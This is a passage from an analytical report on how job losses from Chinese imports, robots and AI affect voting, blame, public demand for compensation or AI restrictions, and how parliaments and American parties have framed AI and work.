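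Part of the answer may be that job losses also affect the opinions of people who keep their jobs. Using surveys of individual voters in Europe, Colantone and Stanig found that a larger import shock in a person's region made them more likely to vote for the radical right. The effect was about as strong among service and public-sector workers, who didn't compete with Chinese factories. The Brexit data gave a similar result. This fits the "mecro-economic" voting that Hall relies on, in which people judge the economy by what is happening to those around them. A survey that compares a laid-off furniture worker with a teacher in the same town will then find little difference, because the local job losses have changed both their opinions.

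Bisbee and Rosendorff offer another explanation, that exposure matters most to people who would struggle to find similar work. They measured how much each occupation's tasks differ from those of other occupations, and how common similar jobs are in the person's state and industry. For example, a fence builder could become a structural steel worker fairly easily, but would need years of study to become a software engineer. Working in an industry exposed to imports reduced support for NAFTA, the North American free trade agreement, by 3 percent on average. Among people whose jobs had few close substitutes, the drop was about 10 percentage points. These workers were also more hostile to foreigners and more supportive of their country staying out of world affairs.

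None of this rules out the cultural explanation. Economic decline could make people more hostile to outsiders, or make their existing hostility matter more when they vote. In either case, hostility would predict votes in surveys better than job loss does. The regional studies are good evidence that job shocks change how people vote, but much weaker evidence of why.

### The Captain Swing riots

In 1830 farm laborers across southern and eastern England smashed the threshing machines that had taken over their winter work, and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing," the name of an imaginary leader. Riots were about 50 percent more likely where farmers had adopted the machines, according to research by Caprettini and Voth that Frey and colleagues cite. The courts had some rioters hanged and sent hundreds to Australia. In June 1832 Parliament passed the Reform Act, which gave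 seats to the growing industrial towns and the vote to many middle-class men. Fear of further unrest was probably one reason, but reformers had been campaigning for decades, and the timing doesn't show how much the riots contributed. Most of the laborers still couldn't vote, and the act did nothing about threshing machines.

### What carries over to AI

The damage from Chinese imports was concentrated in a small number of places. Autor and colleagues think this may be why the political response was so strong, because the losses fell on an identifiable group of voters, many of them men without college degrees who lived in factory towns. Earlier waves of technology had affected rich cities as well as factory towns, so their effects were harder to see. AI looks more like those earlier waves, because much of the work it does well is office work, which is common in every large city and often done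 by graduates.

Suppose AI can do half the work in office jobs and a tenth of the work in all other jobs. Under the exposure formula, a city with 40 percent of its workers in offices would have an exposure of 26 percent, and a town with 30 percent would have an exposure of 22 percent. The city's exposure is less than a fifth higher than the town's, whereas Oakfield's exposure to China was more than double Millbrook's. Even if AI moved a great many votes, a study that compares regions might find almost nothing, because votes would have shifted in every region. A null result in the first regional studies of AI and voting would therefore be weak evidence that voters don't care.

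The individual measure of Anelli and colleagues is more promising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI has so far most clearly affected young people who never get hired. These people have no current occupation to classify, but researchers could estimate which jobs a 23-year-old with a given degree would probably have found in 2021.

The same number of angry voters might also flip fewer seats. Michigan and Pennsylvania had many exposed factory workers and very close elections. If AI mostly hurts graduates in big cities that already vote heavily Democratic, a swing of several points there may not change who wins any House seat in November. It could still change who wins the primaries. In the exposed counties without a White majority, liberal Democrats replaced moderate ones while the party kept its seats, and a backlash over AI in the cities could have the same effect.

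There is little reason to assume that these voters would turn to the nationalist right. In the trade and robot studies, the people who did so were mostly White Americans, or Europeans with a radical-right party on the ballot, and many had done factory work. The same Chinese imports moved other American communities to the left. Graduates may respond differently from either group, and how they vote will depend partly on which party takes up their complaint first.

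On the other hand, AI might leave people with fewer jobs to move to. A furniture worker could look for a similar job in an industry that China hadn't entered. A laid-off junior accountant would count as mobile by Bisbee and Rosendorff's measure, because many other office jobs need the same skills. But AI may be closing off those jobs at the same time. If insecurity drives the political response, the usual measures would understate that response.

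These studies also offer only indirect evidence on whether job losses would lead to a law on frontier AI. They measure votes, donations, opinions and television audiences, not whether a government restricted the technology that took the jobs. The closest evidence is on trade policy, where members of Congress from exposed districts became more protectionist. Robots also shifted votes, but toward parties and candidates who talked mainly about immigrants, foreign trade and national decline. AI already has a much higher public profile than industrial robots ever had, so more voters may connect it with their losses.

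## Who gets blamed for lost jobs

The economist James Ingram told a story about an entrepreneur whose factory ran on technology so advanced that it needed hardly any workers. The public admired the entrepreneur until a journalist discovered that the goods were secretly made abroad, and then condemned the same entrepreneur for destroying American jobs. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc retell the story in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* because real politics often works the same way. Carrier's plan to move work abroad from its Indianapolis furnace plant became a focal point of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. When the grocery chain Kroger opened an Ohio warehouse in 2021 with more than a thousand robots doing work that people used to do, a union president complained, but there was little other reaction.

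The policies voters want seem to depend on whom they blame for lost jobs, which matters for AI safety. Someone who blames AI companies may ask for limits on AI, while someone who blames immigrants will probably ask for border controls. Gordon Hanson, one of the economists who first measured the China shock, has argued, perhaps rightly, that governments should not base their response on "the identity of the culprit", because losing a job does the same damage whatever the cause.

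### Workers at risk from machines

Studies of industrial robots show that exposed workers moved toward parties that talked about immigrants and trade, but they don't show whether those workers knew that machines were the problem. In *Misattributed blame*, Wu (2021) argues that many did not. Wu took a large national survey from 2016 in which Americans described their jobs in their own words, matched 2,652 of these descriptions to occupations, and gave each an estimated risk of automation between 0 and 1. Workers at higher risk were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements, even after Wu accounted for education, party, nationalism, import competition and how easily an employer could move the job abroad.

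Only three of the survey's 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Politicians had given voters little reason to think about either. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) note in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* that parties had blamed trade and immigration and had not mobilized voters against technology. Wu suggests that a tariff or a border wall is easier to sell to voters as a remedy than slowing innovation, especially when most people like what technology does for them.

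Wu's correlation can't prove that these workers blamed the wrong culprit. Jobs that machines can easily do may differ from other jobs in ways the survey didn't record, and those differences could turn people against trade. Respondents also gave their views on policies, not on who was to blame. A cashier who expects to lose work to self-checkout machines could understand the cause and still want tighter borders, because the cashier will have to look for other low-paid work, perhaps in competition with immigrants.

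To deal with part of this problem, Wu repeated the analysis among people whose jobs face little competition from imports, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Even in this group, those at higher risk of automation were more opposed to trade and immigration. Imports had probably not hurt these people directly, which makes misplaced blame more plausible. But restaurant servers do compete with immigrants for work, and firefighters may oppose trade because it hurt their neighbors.

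### Telling people about automation

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether people who oppose trade would change their minds if they had better information about what threatens their jobs. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people shown evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs kept their views on immigration and trade, and didn't become more supportive of retraining. Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Trump, and that some may feel threatened by groups such as immigrants and foreign workers.

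Zhang's results count against the idea that people oppose trade simply because nobody has told them about robots. But a short text in a survey may not change views shaped by years of campaign speeches. People can also accept that robots threaten jobs and still believe that immigrants do too.

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, ran an experiment closer to a real layoff. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a news-style article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce. Some read a version that gave no reason, and others read that machines would take over part of the production. On average, reading about the machines did not change people's support for helping the workers, for taxing and regulating firms, or for tariffs and immigration limits. It did make them more likely to think firms were justified in automating, and more worried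 about American jobs in general, though no more worried about their own.

When the article gave no reason for the layoffs, respondents who said they had already lost a job to robots or foreign competition supported tariffs and immigration limits more than others did. This difference disappeared when the article named automation as the cause. Ladreit concludes that the hostility to trade and immigration that follows automation comes partly from misperceptions about the cause of job losses. This is better evidence of misplaced blame than Wu's correlation, but it comes from a subgroup, and some of its members may really have lost their jobs to foreign competition.

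Zhang told people about a general threat, while Ladreit told them why one company was cutting jobs. The second kind of information may be more effective, at least for people who have lost a job before. Employers who announce AI layoffs give the public this kind of information, which should make people less likely to blame foreigners. But rejected graduates seldom get a reason from employers, so these graduates could suspect AI, an offshore office or foreign applicants. And if AI helps companies move call centers abroad, a worker they lay off could be right to blame both AI and offshoring.

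Wu later ran a similar experiment, which Ladreit summarizes. Reading about automation layoffs had no average effect on support for trade and immigration restrictions, although the effect varied by party. But it made people more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology. Wu's comparison group didn't read about any layoffs, so part of this increase could be a reaction to job losses of any kind. Still, the added support was for limits on the technology itself, which a backlash would need to produce to affect AI companies.

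### Why offshoring provokes a stronger reaction

To compare offshoring and automation directly, Baccini and colleagues asked 3,505 Americans between December 2021 and January 2022 to imagine that a company in their area was laying off 1,000 employees. Each respondent read one of three reasons, assigned at random: the company was moving production abroad, replacing the workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how good different kinds of leader would be at preventing such layoffs.

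Baccini and colleagues combined the ratings into two scores. The "thin" populism score averages the ratings for a political outsider and for a politician who listens to the people. The "thick" populism score averages the ratings for a politician who accepts that force is sometimes necessary, one who doesn't feel constrained by rules, and one who does whatever it takes for local constituents even if it upsets others.

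| Cause of the layoffs | Thin populism | Thick populism |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 6.26 | 5.01 |
| New technology | 6.33 | 5.06 |
| Production moving abroad | 6.34 | 5.23 |

Only the 5.23 score clearly differs from the bankruptcy score in its column. The effect is small, about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale, and the difference between offshoring and technology is only just statistically significant. Offshoring made respondents slightly more willing to accept leaders who break rules and use force. It didn't increase their wish for outsiders who listen to the people, perhaps because that wish was already strong.

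Baccini and colleagues think offshoring has this effect because it benefits an identifiable out-group, foreign workers. On this view, White Americans who feel their group is losing ground see an offshored job as a gain for someone else at their expense, while a robot doesn't belong to any rival group. To test this, they asked respondents to guess how many of the 1,000 laid-off workers would be non-White. The fewer non-White victims people imagined, the more offshoring increased their support for thick populism. The effect was about 0.4 points larger for someone who guessed 300 than for someone who guessed 700. The relationship was weaker for automation and not statistically significant.

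The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers randomly assigned the cause of the layoffs but not people's beliefs about the victims, so people with different beliefs may also differ in other ways. Chance could also easily explain the gap between the offshoring and automation results. White respondents pictured 56 fewer non-White victims per 1,000 workers than other respondents did for offshoring, and 50 fewer for automation. They apparently imagined their own group as the main victim of both.

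Other research does suggest that people care about who gets the job. In experiments by Di Tella and Rodrik, which the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Perceptions of US Labor Market Trends* summarizes, trade shocks increased demand for protectionism more than other shocks that eliminated the same number of jobs, and more so when the jobs went to a developing country than to a rich one. But automation also attracts less anger for simpler reasons. A factory that moves abroad leaves an empty building, while robots can take over tasks gradually, and many people think of technology as progress or as something no politician could stop. People don't seem to have extra sympathy for workers displaced by automation either. In Spain, Kuo, Manzano and Gallego found that people considered them no more deserving of public support than workers displaced by globalization.

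### Whether AI is different

Baccini and colleagues' scenario doesn't say who owns the "new technology." It is easier to blame particular people for AI, because a few American companies build the leading models and their heads appear in the news predicting mass unemployment. If people react more strongly when they can see who gains, AI should provoke more anger than robots did. But that anger would be directed at rich Americans and might have little to do with race or nationality.

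In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues compared generative AI with offshoring in a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Respondents judged invented scenarios whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. The method suits this comparison because both AI and offshoring can lower prices and create some jobs while destroying others. Magistro and colleagues describe attitudes toward the two as having "common microfoundations", meaning that people weigh the gains and losses in similar ways. People may therefore be less lenient toward AI than they were toward robots. But someone who dislikes AI and offshoring for the same reasons could still blame different people for each.

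The writer Jasmine Sun thinks many people have already decided whom to blame. Sun defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it suspect the billionaires behind AI of wanting surveillance as well as layoffs. AI executives supplied much of the evidence for this view. One of Bernie Sanders's viral videos consists largely of clips of them talking about AI.

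*A Seat on the Rocket Ship* recounts Sun's reporting for the New York Times on industry insiders, who were gloomier in private and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". Sun told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that many people in the industry believe only those who own part of a frontier AI company will have economic leverage. People who blame AI's owners for lost jobs therefore partly share a view held by many of those owners' employees.

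The journalist Brian Merchant doubts that most people hold any such worldview. He argued that AI populism is just populism, in a passage quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*. The essay adds that people in China are much more positive about AI even though young people there also struggle to find work, and suggests that they trust their leaders to share the gains. That comparison is weak evidence because China differs from the United States in many other ways, including what people can safely say about government policy.

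Sun and Merchant disagree less than their definitions suggest. Sun also expects most people arguing about AI to care mainly about how it affects beliefs they already hold. *What is Work For?* reports survey results consistent with this. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to see the political system as "rigged", especially if they valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than its pay. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the system may also expect the worst from AI.

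Graduates showed their anger at the 2026 commencement ceremonies. Students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for praising the changes AI would bring, as Gauntlett recounts in *AI*. The booing showed whom they resented, though it was not yet a political backlash. *College students are right to turn against the tech elites*, an opinion piece in The Hechinger Report, argues that the booing was about more than jobs, because students had also grown up with addictive apps and online surveillance.

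AI companies can be scapegoats too. A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, calls AI "the perfect scapegoat" for an economic and social decline that began long before AI. This is partly true, since nobody knows how much of the fall in junior hiring AI has caused. But the companies sell their products partly as a way to do the same work with fewer people, so they are much more closely connected to the losses than immigrants are.

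People's politics can also shift without their blaming anyone. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,041 British adults that gave some participants direct experience of generative AI. Those participants felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet became more supportive of progressive social policy. Political parties may strongly influence who gets blamed. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Magistro's team, which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divisions, a pattern politicians could easily exploit.

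### Threats and violence

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. A few days later, according to Sun, two people aged 23 and 25 shot at the door. Neither attack injured anyone. Earlier that month, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, a local councilman in Indiana who had approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

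Police arrested a man from Texas for the firebombing. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were also looking for a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing at a July 8 hearing, where new details emerged about the suspect's mental health.

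The evidence suggests that these attacks were not revenge for lost jobs. Sun reports that the 20-year-old firebombing suspect had joined an online chat group of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The suspect had also written about existential risk, accusing AI executives of "gambling with your future and the lives of your children". This suggests that the suspect feared AI would kill people rather than take their jobs. Little is known about the motives of the two people accused of the shooting. In Indiana, Gibson had told a public meeting that the data center would create 300 jobs over three years, but the audience booed.

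Most people in the AI safety field, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attacks on him, but reactions on Instagram were different. Sun doesn't blame safety writing for the attacks, but thinks people who use inflammatory language about AI should expect some violence. The firebombing also gives opponents of AI regulation a way to discredit safety advocates, even those who only want testing and audits.

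## What voters want done about AI and work

People worried about AI and work could ask for compensation, rules against catastrophic harm from frontier AI, or restrictions on AI at work, such as a limit on replacing staff with software. Compensation would not restrict which models companies build, but workplace restrictions might slow AI development a little by shrinking the companies' market.

Many pollsters ask only whether people want AI "regulated". Someone who says yes may be thinking of layoffs, deepfakes or a rogue AI system, and the pollster can't tell which. Surveys that name specific policies are more useful, but most of those policies concern jobs and incomes.

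### Compensation

Helping displaced workers is popular whatever the cause of their job loss. In August and September 2022, Ladreit asked Americans who had just read about unexplained layoffs what the government should do. About three-quarters supported retraining, and about as many supported financial help for people who lose their jobs. Taxing firms, regulating them, raising tariffs and restricting immigration each had more supporters than opponents, but 25 to 35 percent of respondents took no side. People who had previously been unemployed were more supportive than others of financial help and of taxing firms.

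British opinion looks similar. In a survey of 2,000 people in the UK from April 16 to 22, 2026, reported in King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 69 percent were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses and 57 percent expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates. According to Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*, 53 percent backed government-guaranteed retraining, and the same share backed a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to retraining. The tax is partly a restriction, because it would make replacing a person more expensive.

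Some people want the public to own part of the AI companies. In July 2026, Cawley reported growing support among American employees for making AI companies put half of their stock into a public wealth fund (*More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*). Such a fund would spread the gains from AI, but it would also give the public a financial reason to want the companies to grow quickly.

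It is less clear that people who feel threatened by AI want more redistribution than everyone else. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of western Europe, argues that exposure to AI is more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it, because many highly exposed workers expect AI to raise their productivity and pay. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (2025), Green, Grant and colleagues asked British workers whether they expected to win or lose from AI. About 10 percent expected to win and 24 percent to lose, and the two groups supported redistribution to a similar degree. If expected gains weakened support for redistribution, the expected winners should have been less supportive than the expected losers.

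Green and colleagues found that winners and losers differed on immigration and on spending on education and training. A politician who wanted to set the two groups against each other would therefore have more success using immigration than taxes and benefits. Part of the difference may come from the makeup of the groups, since education, gender, age and employment sector all helped predict whether people expected to win or lose.

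Money may also be a poor substitute for a job. *What is Work For?*, published in November 2026, asked workers in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income they would need to give up their job. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. That share was about the same across income groups. Workers who thought AI was likely to automate their job asked for less, perhaps because they didn't expect to keep it for long. These answers are about leaving by choice, and people might feel differently about the same payment after a layoff.

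### Limits on AI at work

The largest survey on workplace rules, described by Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, covered 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea and nine European countries, including Britain, Germany, Italy and Poland. They date the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one part of the paper and to 2024–2025 in another, both well before the arguments over frontier AI in the fall of 2026.

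Respondents' support for strict regulation of workplace AI was highest in scenarios where AI eliminated jobs without increasing firms' profits. Support fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but AI's effect on jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum, and voters for radical-right parties responded to it as much as anyone.

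Surprisingly, people were not strictest when firms profited from the layoffs, which suggests that resentment of rich companies did not drive their answers. They seem to have weighed the lost jobs against some economic benefit, even one that went to the firm first. Ladreit's respondents reasoned in a similar way when they judged that firms were justified in automating. But most of the campaigning against AI billionaires came after both surveys, and people may now judge those profits more harshly.

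The result on new jobs suggests that anger over jobs may be an unreliable basis for AI safety law. Demand for strict workplace rules may fade if AI visibly creates jobs, but the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon would be just as large.

In an experiment, Anelli, Colantone and colleagues showed workers videos of a large language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation (*What If You See It?*, unpublished manuscript, 2025, summarized in Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). The videos raised support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but had no effect on support for traditional redistribution. In an earlier experiment by Gallego and colleagues, information about technological risks similarly made people more willing to slow the technology down, but no more willing to compensate those it harmed.

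Haslberger and colleagues found nearly the reverse in a British experiment conducted from July 19 to 28, 2023. They asked 504 people to use ChatGPT for three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. Another 537 people did the same tasks without it. Those who used ChatGPT became less supportive of government limits on AI and more supportive of progressive social policy. The researchers suggest that these participants expected to benefit personally and wanted the government to look after people who wouldn't.

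Haslberger's participants had an assistant to help them with somebody else's tasks, while the workers in Anelli's study watched a machine do their own. People may want to share the gains when AI helps them, and to limit AI when it could replace them. The timing could matter too, since ChatGPT in July 2023 was far less capable than later models. Haslberger's participants also probably liked the technology more than most people did, because they all already had ChatGPT accounts when most people had never used it.

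*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a preprint by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2024), reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about how they thought AI would affect consumers and workers. A significant portion saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills, and these people tended to prefer policies that delay job losses. This is only a correlation, but together with the experiments it suggests that people who feel threatened by AI will ask for restrictions before they ask for money.

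That doesn't make restriction more popular than compensation overall. Support for retraining is already so high that a threat has less room to raise it. Ladreit found that naming automation as the cause of layoffs didn't increase support for compensation or regulation, perhaps because the comparison group had also read about layoffs.

### Political messages and petitions

A backlash needs people who will act to get the policies they want. Battiston and colleagues measured both support for intervention and willingness to act in a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, from October 10 to November 4, 2024. Among the 3,304 people in the control group, who read no political message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about it on Change.org.

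Everyone else read one of three versions of a statement from an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, with policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Respondents could then sign one of three petitions matching these messages, or none. The table shows how far each group differed from the control group, in percentage points.

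| Message | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The optimistic and balanced messages made people less willing to sign. The pessimistic message, the closest to what an opponent of AI would say, had no clear effect.

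Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, and that this helps explain why parties have been slow to campaign on it. Their results support only a narrower conclusion. Politicians who praise AI or stress both sides may calm people down slightly. A politician who attacks AI can increase demand for government action without making people less willing to sign petitions, but one such speech doesn't recruit new activists.

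The optimistic message mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, while the balanced message reduced support for the optimistic one. The overall drop in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear view about AI and jobs beforehand. In the United States, each message cut willingness by about 5 points. The drops in Germany and Italy were smaller and could be due to chance, but Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries.

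People over 65 reacted differently. The pessimistic message made them 6.7 points more willing to sign a petition. Their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points, but their willingness to sign the other two did not rise. This is one of many subgroups in the study, so the result could be due to chance, but it would still interest campaigners because older people tend to vote at high rates.

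About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent, some 340 people, did so on the website. Just over half of these signed the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't link these signatures to the messages people had read, so the table shows effects only on stated willingness.

The effects on policy views didn't last. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people in December 2024 and January 2025, the groups no longer differed in what they wanted the government to do. Half of the respondents said they had become politically active on the topic or would do so, but they mostly meant talking to family, friends and colleagues. A real campaign would repeat its message for months, through politicians voters already know and trust, and could have larger effects than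 a three-paragraph statement from a stranger.

### Whether fear for one's job leads to support for frontier AI rules

Large majorities want oversight of AI. In all 11 countries that Sacchi and Buzzelli describe, most people favored an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, with support ranging from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom. In the King's College survey, two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported in October that 74 percent of American voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

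A government could use such an agency to test frontier models, and the British answer suggests people would accept some delay in return. But none of these questions specifies what the regulator should prevent, so an agency that checked hiring software for bias and never tested a frontier model would also be consistent with the answers.

Nobody has properly tested whether fear of losing their own jobs makes people more likely to support rules against catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The experiment by Anelli and colleagues comes close, since it made the threat personal and raised support for AI regulation. But workers who have just watched AI do their job may want regulation that protects the job, and would have no particular reason to care whether models are tested for their ability to help make biological weapons.

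Haslberger and colleagues asked about catastrophe in general terms and found that using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. It didn't change people's fear for their own jobs, so the experiment can't show what a rise in that fear would do.

Battiston and colleagues asked people for up to two reasons for or against intervention. Across the whole sample, about 30 percent mentioned job losses, while 39 percent made other arguments against AI, such as security risks or harm to humanity. Evidently, many people had worries about AI beyond work even in 2024. But the pessimistic message, which was about jobs, made only the arguments about job losses more common. This suggests that worry about work doesn't easily spill over into worry about security or humanity. People could give only two reasons, though, so job losses may have crowded out other concerns. The message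 also didn't change people's estimates of the risk to their own jobs, so the result is more about worry for the country's jobs than for one's own.

A better test would start by showing some workers, chosen at random, that AI can do their job, and checking that this made them more afraid of losing it. It would then ask separate questions about retraining, limits on workplace AI and safety tests for frontier models. It would also have to make people choose, for example between a bill that protects jobs and one that requires those tests, because almost everyone will agree to a safety test if they give up nothing for it. Without such a study, a politician who sees that 74 percent of voters want AI regulated can't tell how many of them would mind if the law covered only jobs.

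## How parties have taken up AI and jobs

Fear of losing a job to AI can change an election result only if the candidates differ on what to do about AI. A politician first has to blame AI for job losses, promise a remedy and run against someone who doesn't. This takes time, as it did with the China shock, which didn't bring Republicans extra House seats until 2010. Local ballot measures are an exception because voters can decide the question themselves, as they did on data centers in 41 contests in November 2026.

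Politicians also decide what kind of problem to treat AI as. A forecast that offices will need fewer junior staff could lead one party to propose a training program, another a tax on automation, and a third subsidies for AI companies so that the new jobs are created in its own country.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg studied these choices using 1,514,950 speeches by members of 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, which left 19,411. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to select those that connected AI to work, which left 5,317. Of these, 3,076 made a direct connection, such as a remark about wages or workplace monitoring, and the rest made a looser one, for example through productivity.

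The model recorded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity, or both. It also recorded up to two responses that the speaker proposed, from four types:

- Enabling adoption covers public investment, infrastructure and help for firms that want to use AI.
- Regulation and restriction covers everything from workers' rights over automated decisions to moratoriums and robot taxes.
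- Training covers reskilling, schools and AI literacy.
- Compensation covers unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income.

The model received the text of each speech but not the speaker's party, although some speeches must have revealed it. A human coder who labeled 538 of the speeches agreed with the model 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, a second coder agreed 85.8 percent of the time. The labels should be good enough to compare large groups of parties.

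Enabling adoption made up 55.2 percent of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent and compensation 2.3 percent. Voters also like training, but they like financial help for people who lose their jobs too, and politicians hardly mentioned it. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have produced a large, stable group of losers who could demand compensation.

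The figure for regulation and restriction overstates how keen politicians were to protect jobs. In an exploratory breakdown of these speeches by topic, 36 percent were about copyright and protection for the media and creative industries, 27 percent about safeguards against displacement, 24 percent about regulation that would leave room for innovation, and 13 percent about human oversight and the software that manages workers. Safeguards against displacement were therefore only about 6 percent of all the responses (0.27 × 21.8), or roughly one for every nine proposals to speed AI up.

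AI and work was also a minor subject, though its share of all speeches rose from about 0.2 percent in 2023 to just under 0.6 percent in the first four months of 2026.

Parties paid it similar amounts of attention but described it very differently:

| Party family | Effect of AI on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90% of speeches, an opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
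| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between restriction and enabling adoption |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enabling adoption |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | An opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Enabling adoption |

The percentages cover speeches that took a clear view of AI's effect. A speech that called AI both a threat and an opportunity counted as both.

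### Why the radical right praises AI

The radical right's enthusiasm for AI is surprising, because research on industrial robots suggests that these parties could win votes by warning about it. Chueri and Törnberg think parties interpret a new technology through what they already talk about, more than through the risks their voters face. The radical right already talks about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, which fits a call for more AI much better than it fits union-negotiated rules on how employers may use software.

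The two findings are compatible. Radical-right parties gained support from the spread of robots without campaigning against them, and they may expect to do the same with AI. A speech blaming immigrants for unemployment would be among the 5,317 speeches only if it also mentioned AI. The danger for AI safety is that people who lose work to AI could help elect a government that wants to build it faster.

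Their voters might not support this. In Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey, job losses made them, like other voters, want stricter workplace rules. This gives a radical-right politician an opportunity to campaign against AI. The speeches end in April 2026, so they don't cover the rest of the year.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. This may be because governments have to answer for economic growth and want their own AI strategies to look good. If so, a party that promises limits on AI in opposition may become less keen on them in office. But the comparison doesn't track the same parties as they enter government, so it can't show that taking office changed their views.

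Speeches are also an unreliable guide to votes. A member can praise AI in the chamber and still vote for a bill that restrains it, or call for limits knowing that a bill to impose them will fail. The study included only speeches about work, so it left out any that discussed biological weapons or loss of control without mentioning work. It therefore can't show whether the radical left, the strongest supporter of limits on AI at work, also wants safety tests for frontier AI.

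### Divisions within the American parties

Members of Congress mostly presented AI as an opportunity in this period, but neither American party is united on it. Donald Trump's coalition includes investors and executives who want to build AI quickly, often called the tech right, and nationalists who distrust them. Soon after the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Leicht thought that a Republican turn against AI would break up this alliance and lose the party large donations and some of its appeal to younger people in cities. Steve Bannon, from the nationalist wing, joined Bernie Sanders in September 2026 to demand a stop to AI. Trump sided with the tech right, writing in August that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

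Some Republicans looked for a middle position. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which failed to pass. It would have addressed the complaint about electricity bills by stopping data centers from shifting the cost of grid upgrades to households and small businesses, while leaving companies free to build.

Among Democrats and their allies, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are the best-known supporters of restricting AI. In October 2025 Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and in March 2026 he and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centers. Other Democrats want rules for AI without stopping construction, and some are friendly enough to the industry that its donors have set up a fund for Democratic candidates. Chueri and Törnberg found a similar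 division among social democrats, who gave some speeches about the threat to workers and others about investment and modernization.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters worried about AI and jobs could therefore learn little from a candidate's party label. Members of the same party may still disagree, since a party split evenly between skeptics and boosters would have the same average as one full of moderates.

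### Whose voters are more exposed

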